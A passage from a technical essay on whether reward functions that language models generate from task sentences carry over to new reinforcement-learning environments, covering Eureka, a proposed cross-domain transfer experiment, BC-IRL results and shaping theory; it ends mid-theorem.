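# Testing whether objectives written in language carry over to new environments

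## How a sentence becomes a training objective, and the claim to be tested

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent acts, a rule assigns a number called a reward to what happened, and training changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Someone has to write that rule, and it is hard to get right. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a poll in which 92% of researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results are sub-optimal.

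Since 2023, several research groups have used large language models for much of this work. The models take a goal in ordinary English and write the rule as computer code. The result is a language-derived objective, which is a goal stated in a sentence and converted into something an agent can train on. A sentence like "cover the area without duplicating work" makes sense for both cleaning robots in an office and drones over a forest, and people carry such instructions from one setting to another without much trouble. Experiments have to test whether the training objective made from the sentence carries over as well. The results also bear on the stronger claim that language models write good rewards because they understand what the sentence means.

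### One arm, one cabinet door

In one simulated task, a robot arm has to open a cabinet door. The *environment* consists of the possible states of the arm and cabinet, the actions available to the arm, and the rules that determine which state follows from a given state and action. Those rules are the *dynamics*. Stiffening the hinge changes the dynamics but not the cabinet's appearance or the goal. In the version of this task that Ma and colleagues use, the *policy* is a learned rule that, at every step, takes 23 numbers describing the arm's situation and produces 9 numbers that set its next movement.

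*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as a framework for agents that learn to maximise a scalar reward from experience. Because the reward is scalar, whatever a person wants from the arm has to be expressed as one number per step, which the *reward function* computes. The simplest reward function for the cabinet gives 1 when the door is open far enough and 0 otherwise.

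That simple reward function captures the goal accurately but is nearly useless at the start of training. An untrained arm almost never opens the door, so nearly every attempt earns zero, no matter how close it came. The usual remedy is *shaping*, which adds increasing rewards for intermediate steps, such as bringing the gripper closer to the handle, closing on it, and pulling. Shaping speeds up learning, but it can also reward the wrong behavior. If the arm earns a bonus for every time step it spends near the handle, it may learn to hover there and never pull.

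For this reason, designers also use a *task score*, a measure of success that is independent of the reward. For the cabinet, it is the share of attempts that end with the door open, so the hovering arm collects plenty of reward but scores zero. The task score is also the only fair basis for comparing two reward functions, because one may give rewards in the hundreds and the other in fractions of a point.

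Ma and colleagues formalize this with an environment M, a reward function R, a learning algorithm A_M that trains a policy on R inside M, and a task score F. The designer looks for the R that maximizes F(A_M(R)). Because training takes place in M, the same R and the same algorithm yield a different policy in a different environment, and perhaps a much worse score. So a reward function is good or bad only relative to the environment in which an agent trains on it and, as Ma and colleagues point out, to the learning algorithm and its settings.

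### From task sentence to reward program

With language models the problem gains one more ingredient, a *task sentence*. For the cabinet it reads "To open the cabinet door". Given that sentence and the environment's code, the model has to write a *reward program*, which is a reward function in executable form, and the program should lead to a high task score. Eureka, the system that Ma and colleagues built around GPT-4, does it in a loop:

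1. The model receives the task sentence and the environment's source code, minus any reward code that the environment already has. A script first trims the source to the parts that define the state and action variables. General instructions come along too: return working Python, list every component of the reward separately, use no variable that the environment lacks.
2. The model writes 16 candidate programs independently of one another. Some crash. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.
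3. A fixed learning algorithm trains a policy on each working candidate, and the task score ranks the results.
4. The best candidate goes back to the model together with a text record of how its training went: the value of each reward component, and the task score, at intervals along the way. Ma and colleagues call this record "reward reflection". The prompt adds some rules of thumb. If a component barely moved during training, for example, the model should rescale it, rewrite it or drop it.
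5. The model writes 16 new candidates on that basis, and the cycle repeats for five rounds.

Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times per environment, which produced up to 400 candidate programs for a single task. Each candidate may need its own training run, so the method is practical only because a fast simulator can train many policies in parallel.

In one of their printed examples, a robot hand has to turn an object. The first draft of the reward combined a term for rotation with a term for the distance between fingertips and object. Later versions made the adjustments a human reward engineer makes over a week of failed runs. They changed a constant in the rotation term, replaced the raw distance with a quantity that shrinks smoothly as the fingers move away, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

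On 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's programs beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The experts had the advantage of having designed the benchmark tasks, and the learning algorithm's settings were tuned to their rewards. Eureka's main advantage was the number of attempts it made. Its first drafts scored below the human rewards on average, and its programs overtook them only in later rounds. When Ma and colleagues reduced the feedback to the task score alone, leaving out the record of each reward component, the average normalised score fell by 28.6% on the nine tasks where they measured this.

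*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach to Eureka, but uses feedback from a person instead of training statistics. It gives a language model a compact description of the environment, written as Python classes, along with a list of helpful functions and, in some runs, a worked example from another task. Running the generated code to catch errors cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. After training, a user watches videos of the policy and comments in plain language, and the model revises the reward. Even without that feedback, the generated rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. The same method taught two simulated robots six new movements, such as a back flip, with success rates between 94% and 100%. Xie and colleagues judged success themselves by watching 100 attempts per movement.

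One of the six movements shows how much a short sentence leaves open. A four-legged robot called Ant was trained to lie down, and it did so with a success rate of 98%, but with its body the wrong way up. It lay down as the user wanted only after the user added that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up" and the robot was trained a second time.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how systems of 2025 and 2026 kept this loop but changed its parts. Some use little compute to screen candidates before any full training run, some add a visual check of the trained behaviour, and some let an agent edit the whole training setup along with the reward. In other systems, the model also directs the search. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), for example, an agent works out its search strategy at run time from the record of past evaluations.

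The loop draws on more than the sentence to produce the final reward program, and this is what matters most for the question of transfer. It also uses the environment's code, which often reveals much about what to reward. A variable named after the cabinet's position, for example, is a strong hint. From the second round on, the loop also uses the task score, measured in the same environment where the reward has to work.

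Selecting candidates by score can make up for a flawed task sentence. Ma and colleagues took their task sentences from the official benchmark descriptions where they could, and a few of these seem to describe the wrong goal. The description of a two-handed task named DoorOpenInward asks for an open door "to be closed", but its score counts a success when the distance between door handles exceeds 0.5, which seems to mean the door is open. A search that keeps whatever scores best has a better chance of recovering from such a sentence than a single draft does. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods under equal budgets, and its results are consistent with this. Only four of the thirty design choices tested clearly helped, and one of the four was using task success to select candidates. A high final score therefore shows that the sentence,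 code and search together were enough, but not what the sentence contributed.

### The claim that the model understands the sentence

In their position paper *The End of Reward Engineering* (January 2026), Su, Sun and Yu draw a much broader conclusion from results like Eureka's. They argue that hand-written rewards for teams of agents are becoming obsolete because people can now state the goal in plain language and have a model translate it into a reward. They say the model behind Eureka writes suitable rewards "because it understands what the language description means", and not because it has seen similar tasks before.

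Su and colleagues argue that numerical rewards leave out much of what people mean by an objective. Someone who wants robots to "collaborate efficiently" wants little duplicated effort, a sensible division of tasks, smooth handoffs, and a decent recovery when something fails. A weighted sum of task completion and collision penalties loses most of that. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing has some grasp of what efficient collaboration looks like in many settings, so it can include the missing parts when it writes the reward. If this is right, the setting should matter little. They say that "minimize collisions while maximizing throughput", for example, applies to two agents or twenty, in warehouses or hospitals, whereas hand-tuned weights do not carry over in this way.

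This reading of Eureka goes well beyond the evidence. Su and colleagues speak of its "zero-shot success", and the first drafts were zero-shot, meaning that the model wrote them without any example rewards to copy. But the 83% is for the programs the search produced after repeated feedback from the task score. Each of the 29 tasks also had its own sentence. Nobody tested a sentence on a task other than its own, so Eureka shows that one procedure works for many tasks but not that one sentence works in many environments.

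Su and colleagues concede that direct demonstrations with several agents remain limited. They also warn that different models, or one model under different prompts, may turn the same sentence into substantially different rewards. "Agents should cooperate" could mean that they should share resources, keep out of each other's way, or help each other. This ambiguity is a problem for the thesis that language preserves intent, because a sentence with three reasonable readings preserves it only if the model happens to pick the intended one.

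If a model understands the sentence, it should be able to turn it into a working reward in environments that have little in common except that the sentence applies to them. An experiment can test this consequence of the claim without settling the dispute over what "understands" means.

### The proposed experiment

Su and colleagues propose five experiments, the second of which is about transfer. The hypothesis is that language specifications transfer across structurally different domains and that hand-crafted rewards are domain-specific.

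Part A keeps the kind of task fixed and varies three conditions: the number of agents (2, 5 or 10), the density of obstacles (sparse, medium or dense) and the placement of goals (clustered, uniform or adversarial). Su and colleagues do not say whether they would run all 27 combinations. They would use one language prompt for every variant and compare it with rewards that an engineer tunes for each one. They would measure how far performance degrades from variant to variant and how many settings someone has to readjust by hand.

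Part B is the bold one. The model receives a single sentence, "agents should coordinate to maximize coverage while minimizing redundancy", four separate times, each time with the code of a different domain:

- warehouse logistics
- patrol by several robots
- coverage by a sensor network
- optimisation of traffic flow

The model writes new reward code for each domain, and only the human's sentence stays the same. Su and colleagues say that an engineer working by hand would have to redesign the reward completely every time.

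The coverage sentence is a good choice because it is easy to state but needs a different interpretation in each environment. For a sensor network, coverage is plausibly the area within range of at least one sensor, and redundancy is the overlap between ranges. For patrol robots, coverage has more to do with how often a robot passes each spot, so returning to a spot is sometimes necessary and sometimes wasteful. In the traffic domain, it is not obvious what there is to cover. Su and colleagues supply none of these interpretations. The model has to infer them from the code, and any understanding of the sentence would have to show in how it does this.

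A transfer counts as successful when performance exceeds 80% of a domain-specific baseline. Two other measures are the number of adaptation samples, which is roughly how much extra experience the method needs in the new domain, and the semantic similarity of the four reward programs. It is less clear whether high similarity is desirable, because it might mean either that the model had found a common core in the sentence or that it had missed what distinguishes a warehouse from a road network.

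Su and colleagues expect "near-zero degradation" in Part A and positive transfer in Part B. They say in advance that if cross-domain transfer fails, it would indicate that semantic understanding does not generalise as they had hypothesised. They note that either result would be harder to interpret if the model's training data includes the test environments, the expert baselines are weak, or a sentence contains more information than the reward code it is compared with. They plan to address the first problem with new variants of the environments and checks for prior exposure, and the second by having domain experts review the baselines.

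The design leaves several choices to whoever runs it. It names four domains but no simulators for them, and no task scores for coverage or redundancy. It also leaves open who writes the domain-specific baseline and how much tuning it gets, although the 80% threshold depends on both. The most important open choice is how much feedback the model gets in each new domain. A separate set of comparisons, meant to apply to all five experiments, varies the number of refinement rounds from 0 to 10, and that number greatly affects what Part B tests. With no refinement, the sentence and the code must specify the whole objective, whereas after ten rounds a good score in the traffic domain may be due more to the search than to anything the model took from the word "coverage".

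Part B is also a more even comparison than the hypothesis suggests, because the model writes a new reward for every domain, just as the engineer would. A pass would show that one sentence saved a person four rounds of design work, which is worth knowing, but it would not show that any single reward function generalises. Su and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

The paper only proposes these experiments and reports no results from them. Su and colleagues estimate that the first four would each need roughly 500 to 1,000 GPU-hours and less than 100 dollars in language model fees, so expense alone hardly explains why nobody has reported results. The models they list for comparison (GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro) all date from 2023 or 2024, and anyone running the experiment now would presumably choose others.

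No completed run of either part seems to have been published by October 2026. *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) says that whether a generated reward stays useful under changed conditions is "rarely examined", and it comes closest to examining this. It uses a frozen reward program to train new teams in unseen scenarios of the same family, which tests whether one piece of code can be reused in related environments. Apparently, no published work has tested the coverage sentence in its four domains.

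## Deciding what must carry over, and to which environments

Before running such a test, researchers have to decide what stays the same between the source environment, where the objective was developed, and the target environment, where it is tested. "The objective" can mean the English sentence, the code that a model wrote from it, or a trained network, and one of these may work in the target while another fails. Researchers also have to decide how much the target may differ from the source.

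### Four things that can carry over

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) compares reinforcement learning to running a program, with the environment as the input, the reward function as the program and the policy as the output. Ideally, the same program would work on every input. Language models add an earlier step, in which the model writes the program from a sentence specifying the task. Some systems replace the written program with a reward model, a network trained to score behaviour.

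An experimenter can therefore carry any of four things into the target:

| What carries over | What stays fixed | What happens anew in each target | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task sentence | The sentence and the prompt around it | The model reads the target's code and writes a new reward program, and a new policy trains on it | Sentence, code and model together are enough to produce a working objective there |
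| Reward program | The code, including every constant | A new policy trains from scratch | One rule for giving rewards can guide learning in both environments |
| Learned reward model | The network's weights | A new policy trains from scratch | The network's scores are still useful for behaviour and situations outside its training data |
| Policy | The policy's weights or code | Nothing, or a stated amount of further training | The behaviour itself works in the target, which is no direct evidence about the reward |

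Littman and colleagues give an example in which an agent has to reach a goal without ever touching a bad state, such as a wall. The first of two routes always passes through a bad state for a single step. The second avoids bad states with probability 1 − *p*, but with probability *p* the agent slips into one and stays stuck there forever. The second route is the right choice for any *p* below 1, because the first never satisfies the instruction.

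Suppose that the reward is +1 at the goal and −*r* for each step in a bad state, and that future rewards lose a fifth of their value with every step. The total penalty for being stuck forever is then 5*r*. The certain touch has a penalty of *r*, and the risky route has an average penalty of 5*pr*. With *p* = 0.1, the risky route's penalty is half that of the certain touch, and any *r* above 0.16 makes the agent correctly choose the risky route. With *p* = 0.3, the risky route's penalty is 1.5*r*, so raising *r* makes that route less attractive, and no positive *r* works. The change happens at *p* = 0.2, where the two penalties are equal.

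So changing one number in the environment can break a reward function of this form, while the sentence "reach the goal without touching anything bad" still applies just as well. Littman and colleagues solve this by adding a memory of whether the agent has already touched a bad state, so that the reward function penalizes only the first contact. A language model that reads the new environment's code might add the same memory. The sentence would then pass the test in the same pair of environments where the frozen program fails it.

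*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tests whether a policy carries over. It uses a language model to write a policy as code for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The code then runs unchanged in kitchens with other layouts, with no further calls to the model. It kept much of its performance there, whereas a neural policy from a standard baseline transferred poorly. This is a useful result about readable policies, but the experiment did not transfer a reward function between kitchens.

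### Why the sentence is the weakest case

A test is least demanding when only the task sentence has to carry over. The model reads the target environment's code and can write an entirely new reward from it, so it doesn't have to reuse anything it worked out in the source environment, such as which events to reward or how heavily to weight them.

As with Eureka, the target environment's code and task score may also indicate much of what the reward should be. If a patrol simulator has a variable for the time since each spot's last visit, a competent programmer could guess a reasonable reward without reading the written objective.

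The rest of the prompt has to stay fixed too, including any helper functions the model may call. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with L2R, a 2023 method by Yu and colleagues in which a language model fills in a template describing the desired motion and then writes code that calls reward functions from a hand-made library. To make L2R competitive on their tasks, Ma and colleagues built that library from pieces of the original human rewards where they could. This favored L2R in their comparison, but it would be a serious flaw in a transfer test, because the model would receive parts of an expert's reward for the target environment along with the sentence.

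Still, this weak case matters most for the claim about understanding, because working out what "coverage" means for a sensor network requires interpretation, which a frozen program does not do. The weak case is also the only one of the four that applies easily to environments with nothing in common.

### The fair human comparison

Su and colleagues expect language specifications to transfer and hand-crafted rewards not to. A careless experiment could easily seem to confirm this. For example, the experimenter might run an engineer's warehouse reward unchanged in the traffic simulator, where it fails, but give the model the simulator's code and let it write a new reward, which works.

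The comparison is unfair because only the model saw the target environment. A reward program that the model had written for the warehouse would also fail in traffic, because it too would refer to shelves and robots that the traffic simulator doesn't have.

A fair test compares the model with an engineer who receives the same sentence and code as the model for each target and writes a new reward for it. The engineer should also have the same learning algorithm, number of attempts, and feedback from training runs. If the experiment tests a frozen program from the model, the engineer's program should be frozen too. Giving both sides the same material also removes Su and colleagues' worry about unequal information.

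Existing baselines rarely meet this standard. Eureka compares its rewards with those written by the experts who designed the benchmark tasks, and these experts knew much more about each task than its one-line description conveys. The comparison is a reasonable test of reward quality, but it can't show whether the model infers more from a sentence than a person would.

The way people design rewards also has known weaknesses. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts in a controlled study and found that their rewards were overfitted, meaning they suited the conditions of the trials too closely. So an engineer who develops a reward with one learning algorithm may look worse than they are if the test uses another. The experts also tended to judge how good each action was in each state, although the algorithm maximises the total reward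 over time, so some of their rewards specified the wrong task. With only one engineer, the experiment might mostly measure whether that person made this mistake. Several engineers working separately would give a better comparison, just as several independent drafts give a better picture of the model.

The engineers' results also help interpret the model's failures. If the engineers also do badly in the traffic domain, the problem is probably in the sentence or the code they received, so the model's failure there is weak evidence that it misunderstood anything.

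### An early test that kept reward and policy apart

In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how well a learned reward transfers separately from how well a policy transfers. Their experiments did not involve language. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from expert demonstrations, then tested whether that reward could train new policies in situations the demonstrations did not cover.

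AIRL, the method BC-IRL was compared with, learns a reward by telling the expert's behaviour apart from the agent's. In a simple navigation task with four demonstrated paths to a central goal, AIRL produced an X-shaped reward that was high along the paths and low everywhere else, so an agent that started outside the X got almost no guidance. BC-IRL adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it acts like the expert. In the same task, it produced a reward that rose towards the goal from every direction.

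The main test used a simulated robot arm that had to bring its gripper within 10 centimetres of a target point in at most 20 steps. During reward learning, the target points lay in a cube with 20-centimetre sides, and Szot and colleagues supplied 100 demonstrations. They then enlarged the cube to 25, 40 and 55 centimetres. In one condition they kept only the learned reward and trained a new policy on it in the enlarged cube. In the other they kept only the policy and ran it there without further training. The success rates were:

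| What carried over | 25 cm | 40 cm | 55 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| BC-IRL policy | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| AIRL reward | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| AIRL policy | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

In the original cube, the two rewards had similar success rates, 1.00 for BC-IRL and 0.96 for AIRL. The difference became large only in the biggest cube, which has about 21 times the volume, so about 95% of its target points lie outside the original. A good score in the source environment is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward will transfer.

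The comparison between the reward and policy rows is uneven, though. The new policies had a full training run in the enlarged cube, while the old ones had no experience there, which may explain some of the gap between 0.76 and 0.48. Szot and colleagues also ran a third condition, in which they carried over both the reward and the policy and trained the old policy further. A reward does not always transfer better than a policy, since AIRL's reward did no better than its policy in the largest cube.

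Whether a reward appears to transfer can also depend on how long policies are trained in the target environment. In the navigation task with new starting points, policies trained on AIRL's reward for 5 million steps ended at an average distance of 0.53 from the goal, compared with 0.04 for BC-IRL. After 15 million steps, AIRL's average distance had fallen to 0.08. The result at 5 million steps suggests that AIRL's reward failed to transfer, but the longer run suggests that it transferred and that policies were slow to train on it.

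### How far apart the environments are

In the robot-arm test, only the range of starting and target points changed. That is a long way from moving a sentence from a warehouse to a road network. It helps to grade the changes, from near to far:

- *Parameters.* Some numbers change, but the states, the actions and the form of the rules stay the same. Examples are a wider range of goals, a stiffer cabinet hinge, or a higher chance of slipping.
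- *Layout and team size.* The mechanics are the same, but the walls stand elsewhere or more agents take part. A reward program can run here if nobody wrote fixed positions or a fixed number of agents into it. A neural policy may not even accept the larger team's inputs.
- *Dynamics or body.* The rules take a different form, or the agent has a different body, such as legs instead of wheels. Variables that the old reward code refers to may no longer exist.
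- *Structurally different domains.* The environments share no states or actions, as with warehouse logistics and traffic flow. Old reward code doesn't run at all. A model that scores video could still produce numbers, but they might mean very little.

A stiffer hinge is technically a change in dynamics, but it belongs at the near end because only one number differs. The grades describe what has changed in the environment and don't predict how hard transfer will be. For the slipping agent, moving *p* from 0.1 to 0.3 is a very near change, but it still makes the simple reward fail.

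Environments that look quite different can also work in similar ways. Narasimhan, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2017) studied video games like this in *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The player has to avoid a scorpion in Boulderchase and a spider in Bomberman, but both are moving things that are dangerous to touch. Crowd workers described the objects in each game in plain English ("Red scorpion that moves up and down"). An agent learned in some games to connect these descriptions with what the objects did, then continued learning in new games without being told which objects corresponded across games. Its average reward was up to 14 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods. The text described the environment, not the goal, so this is policy transfer with further training, aided by language. It also shows why experimenters should compare environments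 by their states, actions and rules rather than their artwork.

Su and colleagues' proposed experiment covers this scale unevenly. Part A varies parameters, layout and team size, and Part B goes straight to structurally different domains. If the sentence did well in Part A and badly in Part B, we couldn't tell where between the two it stopped working. Adding a target with a new body or new rules, such as giving the patrol task to flying robots instead of wheeled ones, would narrow this down with moderate extra work. Using at least two targets at each grade would be better still, because a single failure may come from a quirk of one simulator.

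### When someone has to build the mapping

Carrying numerical rewards between unlike environments is possible but requires an extra mechanism. Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Translation via Reward Machine in Semi-Alignable MDPs*, address cases where one can't pair the states of two environments directly and their steps don't line up in time. They call two tasks "semi-alignable" if they are at least partly similar in structure.

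Their method uses *reward machines*, which are small diagrams of the stages of a task, with a reward attached to each move between stages. For the cabinet, the stages might be "away from the handle", "holding the handle" and "door open". A robot that has to open a drawer with a hook could have a diagram of the same shape, even though its body and sensor readings are different.

In the automated version, GPT-4 receives a definition of a reward machine and a description of each environment, including its observations, actions and goal. It writes one machine for the source and one for the target. Hua and colleagues then give the source machine detailed rewards derived from the source task's optimal value function, which gives the best total future reward an agent can obtain from each state. A graph-matching procedure looks for corresponding parts in the two machines and copies the rewards across.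 During training in the target, the target machine tracks which stage the agent has reached, and a standard algorithm trains a new policy on the copied rewards.

Hua and colleagues tested this on simulated walking robots, among other tasks, and report that it made training more efficient. Their learning curves for the four-legged Ant, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah also include a condition that appears to use the reward machine without the copied rewards. This control is important because splitting a task into stages may speed up learning even without transfer.

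The method requires someone to have already solved the source task well enough to know its value function. Hua and colleagues also say that building suitable machines and finding the correspondences remain difficult in complex tasks. If a reward does transfer this way, the success is due at least as much to the mapping as to the reward.

The same is true of a task sentence, except that the mapping is harder to see. When a model turns "redundancy" into overlapping sensor ranges in one domain and repeat visits in another, it is matching parts of the sentence to parts of each environment, but this matching is normally visible only in the finished code. An experimenter can get a clearer record by having the model state, before it writes any code, what each term refers to in the target environment. People can then check the interpretation separately from the programming.

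### Splitting the environments

Before anyone writes a prompt, the experimenter should list the source and target environments and decide who may see the targets. If the test is of a frozen reward program, the targets must stay hidden from both the model and its users. Urgun enforced this in GARDEN with cleaned-up workspaces, restricted commands and logs of what the model did. If the test is of a task sentence, the model needs the target's code to write the reward, so the targets must instead be hidden from the people who word the sentence, write the rest of the prompt and choose the model. Someone who knows that one target is a traffic simulator may pick a word that happens to suit roads.

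The designers should also not run pilots on the target environments. A pilot can unintentionally influence the split, the length of training or the wording of a prompt, and Urgun acknowledges that his own pilots had included one of the held-out combat scenarios. It is safer to adjust settings in spare environments that play no part in the final test. Someone still has to check that each target simulator works, but a person outside the design team can do this and withhold the results until the sentence and the prompt are final.

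Next, independent people should agree that the source and target environments pose the same task. Experimenters can easily skip this step because every environment uses the same sentence. But if "maximize coverage" has no natural meaning in the traffic simulator, a bad result there shows only that the experimenter chose a poor target. To check, the experimenter can give several judges the sentence and recordings of different behaviours in each environment, without reward code or scores, and ask which behaviours fulfil the sentence better. If the judges disagree widely about a target, the experimenter should drop it or make the sentence more precise before the test begins. The judges' rankings can also show that a task score measures the wrong thing.

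The judges can do this without a reward function because a task is different from a reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) formally defines a task as a set of constraints. A reward function expresses the task in a given environment only if the values it induces there satisfy those constraints. For some combinations of task and environment, no standard reward function, which depends only on the current situation and not on the history, can express the task. Two environments can therefore pose the same task even if they need different rewards, or if one of them has no adequate standard reward.

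Finally, the experimenter should write down the hypothesis and the pass mark before the first run on a target. "The objective generalises" is too vague to be proved wrong. A usable version for the coverage sentence might read: given this sentence, this prompt and the patrol simulator's code, and with no refinement rounds, the model's reward programs will train teams whose average task score is above 80% of the average that three engineers reach from the same material. The 80% comes from Su and colleagues, and the other terms specify what their design leaves open. The document should also fix the number of runs and the training budget, since AIRL's slow recovery shows that the result can depend on that budget. Szot and colleagues' success rate of 0.76 had a standard deviation of 0.16 across runs, so with a pass mark of 0.75 and only a few runs, chance could easily have decided whether the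 method passed.

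## Checking that the right objective could carry over at all

A test of whether an objective carries over is only useful if it is possible to pass. Changing one number in the environment can break a reward function even if nobody has misread the task, as Littman and colleagues showed with their slipping agent. An experimenter who doesn't check for this may blame a language model for a failure that no reward of that form could have avoided.

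### Two rewards that agree until the chute changes

Suppose a sorting robot holds a parcel and has two actions. Action *a* drops the parcel down a chute, which delivers it to bin *x* or bin *y* with equal chance. Action *b* hands the parcel to a human colleague and gives a reward of 0.5. The chute has two candidate reward functions. Reward 1 gives 1 for either bin, and reward 2 gives 2 for bin *x* and 0 for bin *y*.

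| Average pay | Chute, equal chance | Chute, always *y* | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reward 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A fully trained robot uses the original chute under both rewards, so any task score based on the robot's behaviour is the same. Then the chute jams, and everything sent down it lands in *y*. A robot trained on reward 1 still uses the chute, while one trained on reward 2 hands every parcel to the colleague.

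If the task was to get parcels into a bin, reward 2 was wrong from the start, but tests in the source environment and in many target environments couldn't detect the error. When the chute leads to *x* with probability *q*, reward 2 makes the chute worth 2*q*, so the robot's behaviour changes only when *q* drops below 0.25.

### Shaping that is safe under any dynamics

Some differences between rewards are harmless. One form of shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment.

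Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, starts with an unsafe form of bonus. A bicycle has to ride along a row of positions to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can collect more reward by doing this forever than by finishing. Klassen quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm of this happening in practice, in which a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for driving towards its goal drove in circles around its starting point.

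The fix is to give each position a potential, here 0, 3, 6 and 9, and to set the bonus to the new position's potential minus the old one's. A step forward still adds 3, but a step back now subtracts 3. These cancel, so going forward and back lowers the total reward by 2, as it did before the bonus was added.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result. *Potential-based shaping* adds to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a* the amount

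F(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step it lies in the future. Adding up the discounted bonuses over *n* steps gives

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

The intermediate terms cancel, and with γ below 1 and a bounded Φ, the term for the last state shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. This leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the starting state, so no choice of action can change it. The argument doesn't use the transition probabilities, so the result holds under any dynamics. As Klassen shows, the value of every action in a given state drops by the same Φ(*s*), so the actions keep their ranking and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result that, without further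 knowledge of the environment, no other added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

The guarantee requires the bonus to depend on the state that actually follows. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a reward that depends only on the state and the action, with the source's dynamics built in:

r̂(*s*, *a*) = r(*s*, *a*) + γΦ(T(*s*, *a*)) − Φ(*s*),

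where T(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows in the source. In the source, this is the same as proper shaping. Under other dynamics, it pays for progress the action would have made in the old environment. For the cabinet, a bonus based on how far the door has actually moved stays safe. A bonus for turning a motor clockwise, because that pulls the door open in the source, may pay for pushing the door shut once the hinge is on the other side.

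The discount factor has to stay the same too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that can go from *s*₀ to *s*₂ directly or by way of *s*₁. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and someone adds 9 to the reward for the first leg of the detour and subtracts 10 from the reward for the second. The changes cancel, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If an experimenter then lowers γ to 0.8 in the target environment, the detour earns a bonus of 1. With changes a hundred times as large, the bonus would be 100, which could easily outweigh the reward for the actual task.

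Potential-based shaping also preserves only the behaviour that training would eventually reach, and it can change how quickly training gets there. Klassen notes that a good potential approximates the best total reward obtainable from each state, and in a simple grid the distance to the goal gives such an estimate. If the target environment has a wall in the way, the same potential will at first draw the agent towards the wall. The shaping doesn't change which route is best, but a short training run may end before the agent finds it.

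### Rewards that hold up when the dynamics change

Fu and colleagues give a name to the property a transfer test needs. A reward r′ is *disentangled* with respect to the true reward r and a set of dynamics 𝒯 if both lead to the same optimal policy under every T in 𝒯:

π\*(r′, T) = π\*(r, T) for all T ∈ 𝒯.

Whether a reward transfers depends on the set 𝒯 of dynamics as much as on the reward itself. If reward 1 is the true reward for the parcels, reward 2 is disentangled with respect to it for every chute that leads to *x* more than a quarter of the time, but not for chutes that lead there less often. A claim that a reward "transfers" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the dynamics.

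Fu and colleagues also prove a positive result for cases where the true reward and the recovered reward both depend only on the current state. If the recovered reward reproduces the true ranking of actions everywhere in the source, it is disentangled for all dynamics. Their method, AIRL, builds on this result by splitting what it learns into g(*s*) + γh(*s′*) − h(*s*), so that h can absorb the shaping and g(*s*) is left as the reward to carry over.

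The result also requires a "decomposability" condition on the source's dynamics. Fu and colleagues say that it holds, for example, if the agent can eventually get from any state to any other and can also stay where it is. The parcel example shows why a condition like this is needed. Reward 2 depends only on where the parcel ends up, so we can write it as a function of the state alone, but it still fails when the chute jams. The episode ends at the bins, so the robot never has to choose between *x* and *y*, and its behaviour in the source can't show that reward 2 gives them different values.

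Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. This claim needs an exception for potential-based shaping, which also depends on the next state. Ng and colleagues proved that such shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics.

The theorem assumes a perfect fit in every state, but the demonstrations in Szot and colleagues' robot-arm test covered only a small part of the largest cube. AIRL's poor result in that cube therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

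### What one source environment cannot settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, generalise the parcel problem. They define an *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average. If τ₁(*s*, *a*) gives the probabilities of the next state in the source, R₂ is an S′-redistribution of R₁ when, for every state and action,

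E[R₁(*s*, *a*, S′)] = E[R₂(*s*, *a*, S′)], with S′ drawn from τ₁(*s*, *a*).

Reward 2 is an S′-redistribution of reward 1 for the original chute. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 then shows how much freedom this leaves. Take any reward R₁, any source and target probabilities τ₁ and τ₂, and any function L(*s*, *a*) whatsoever. There is always an R₂, produced from R₁ by S′-redistribution under τ₁, such that

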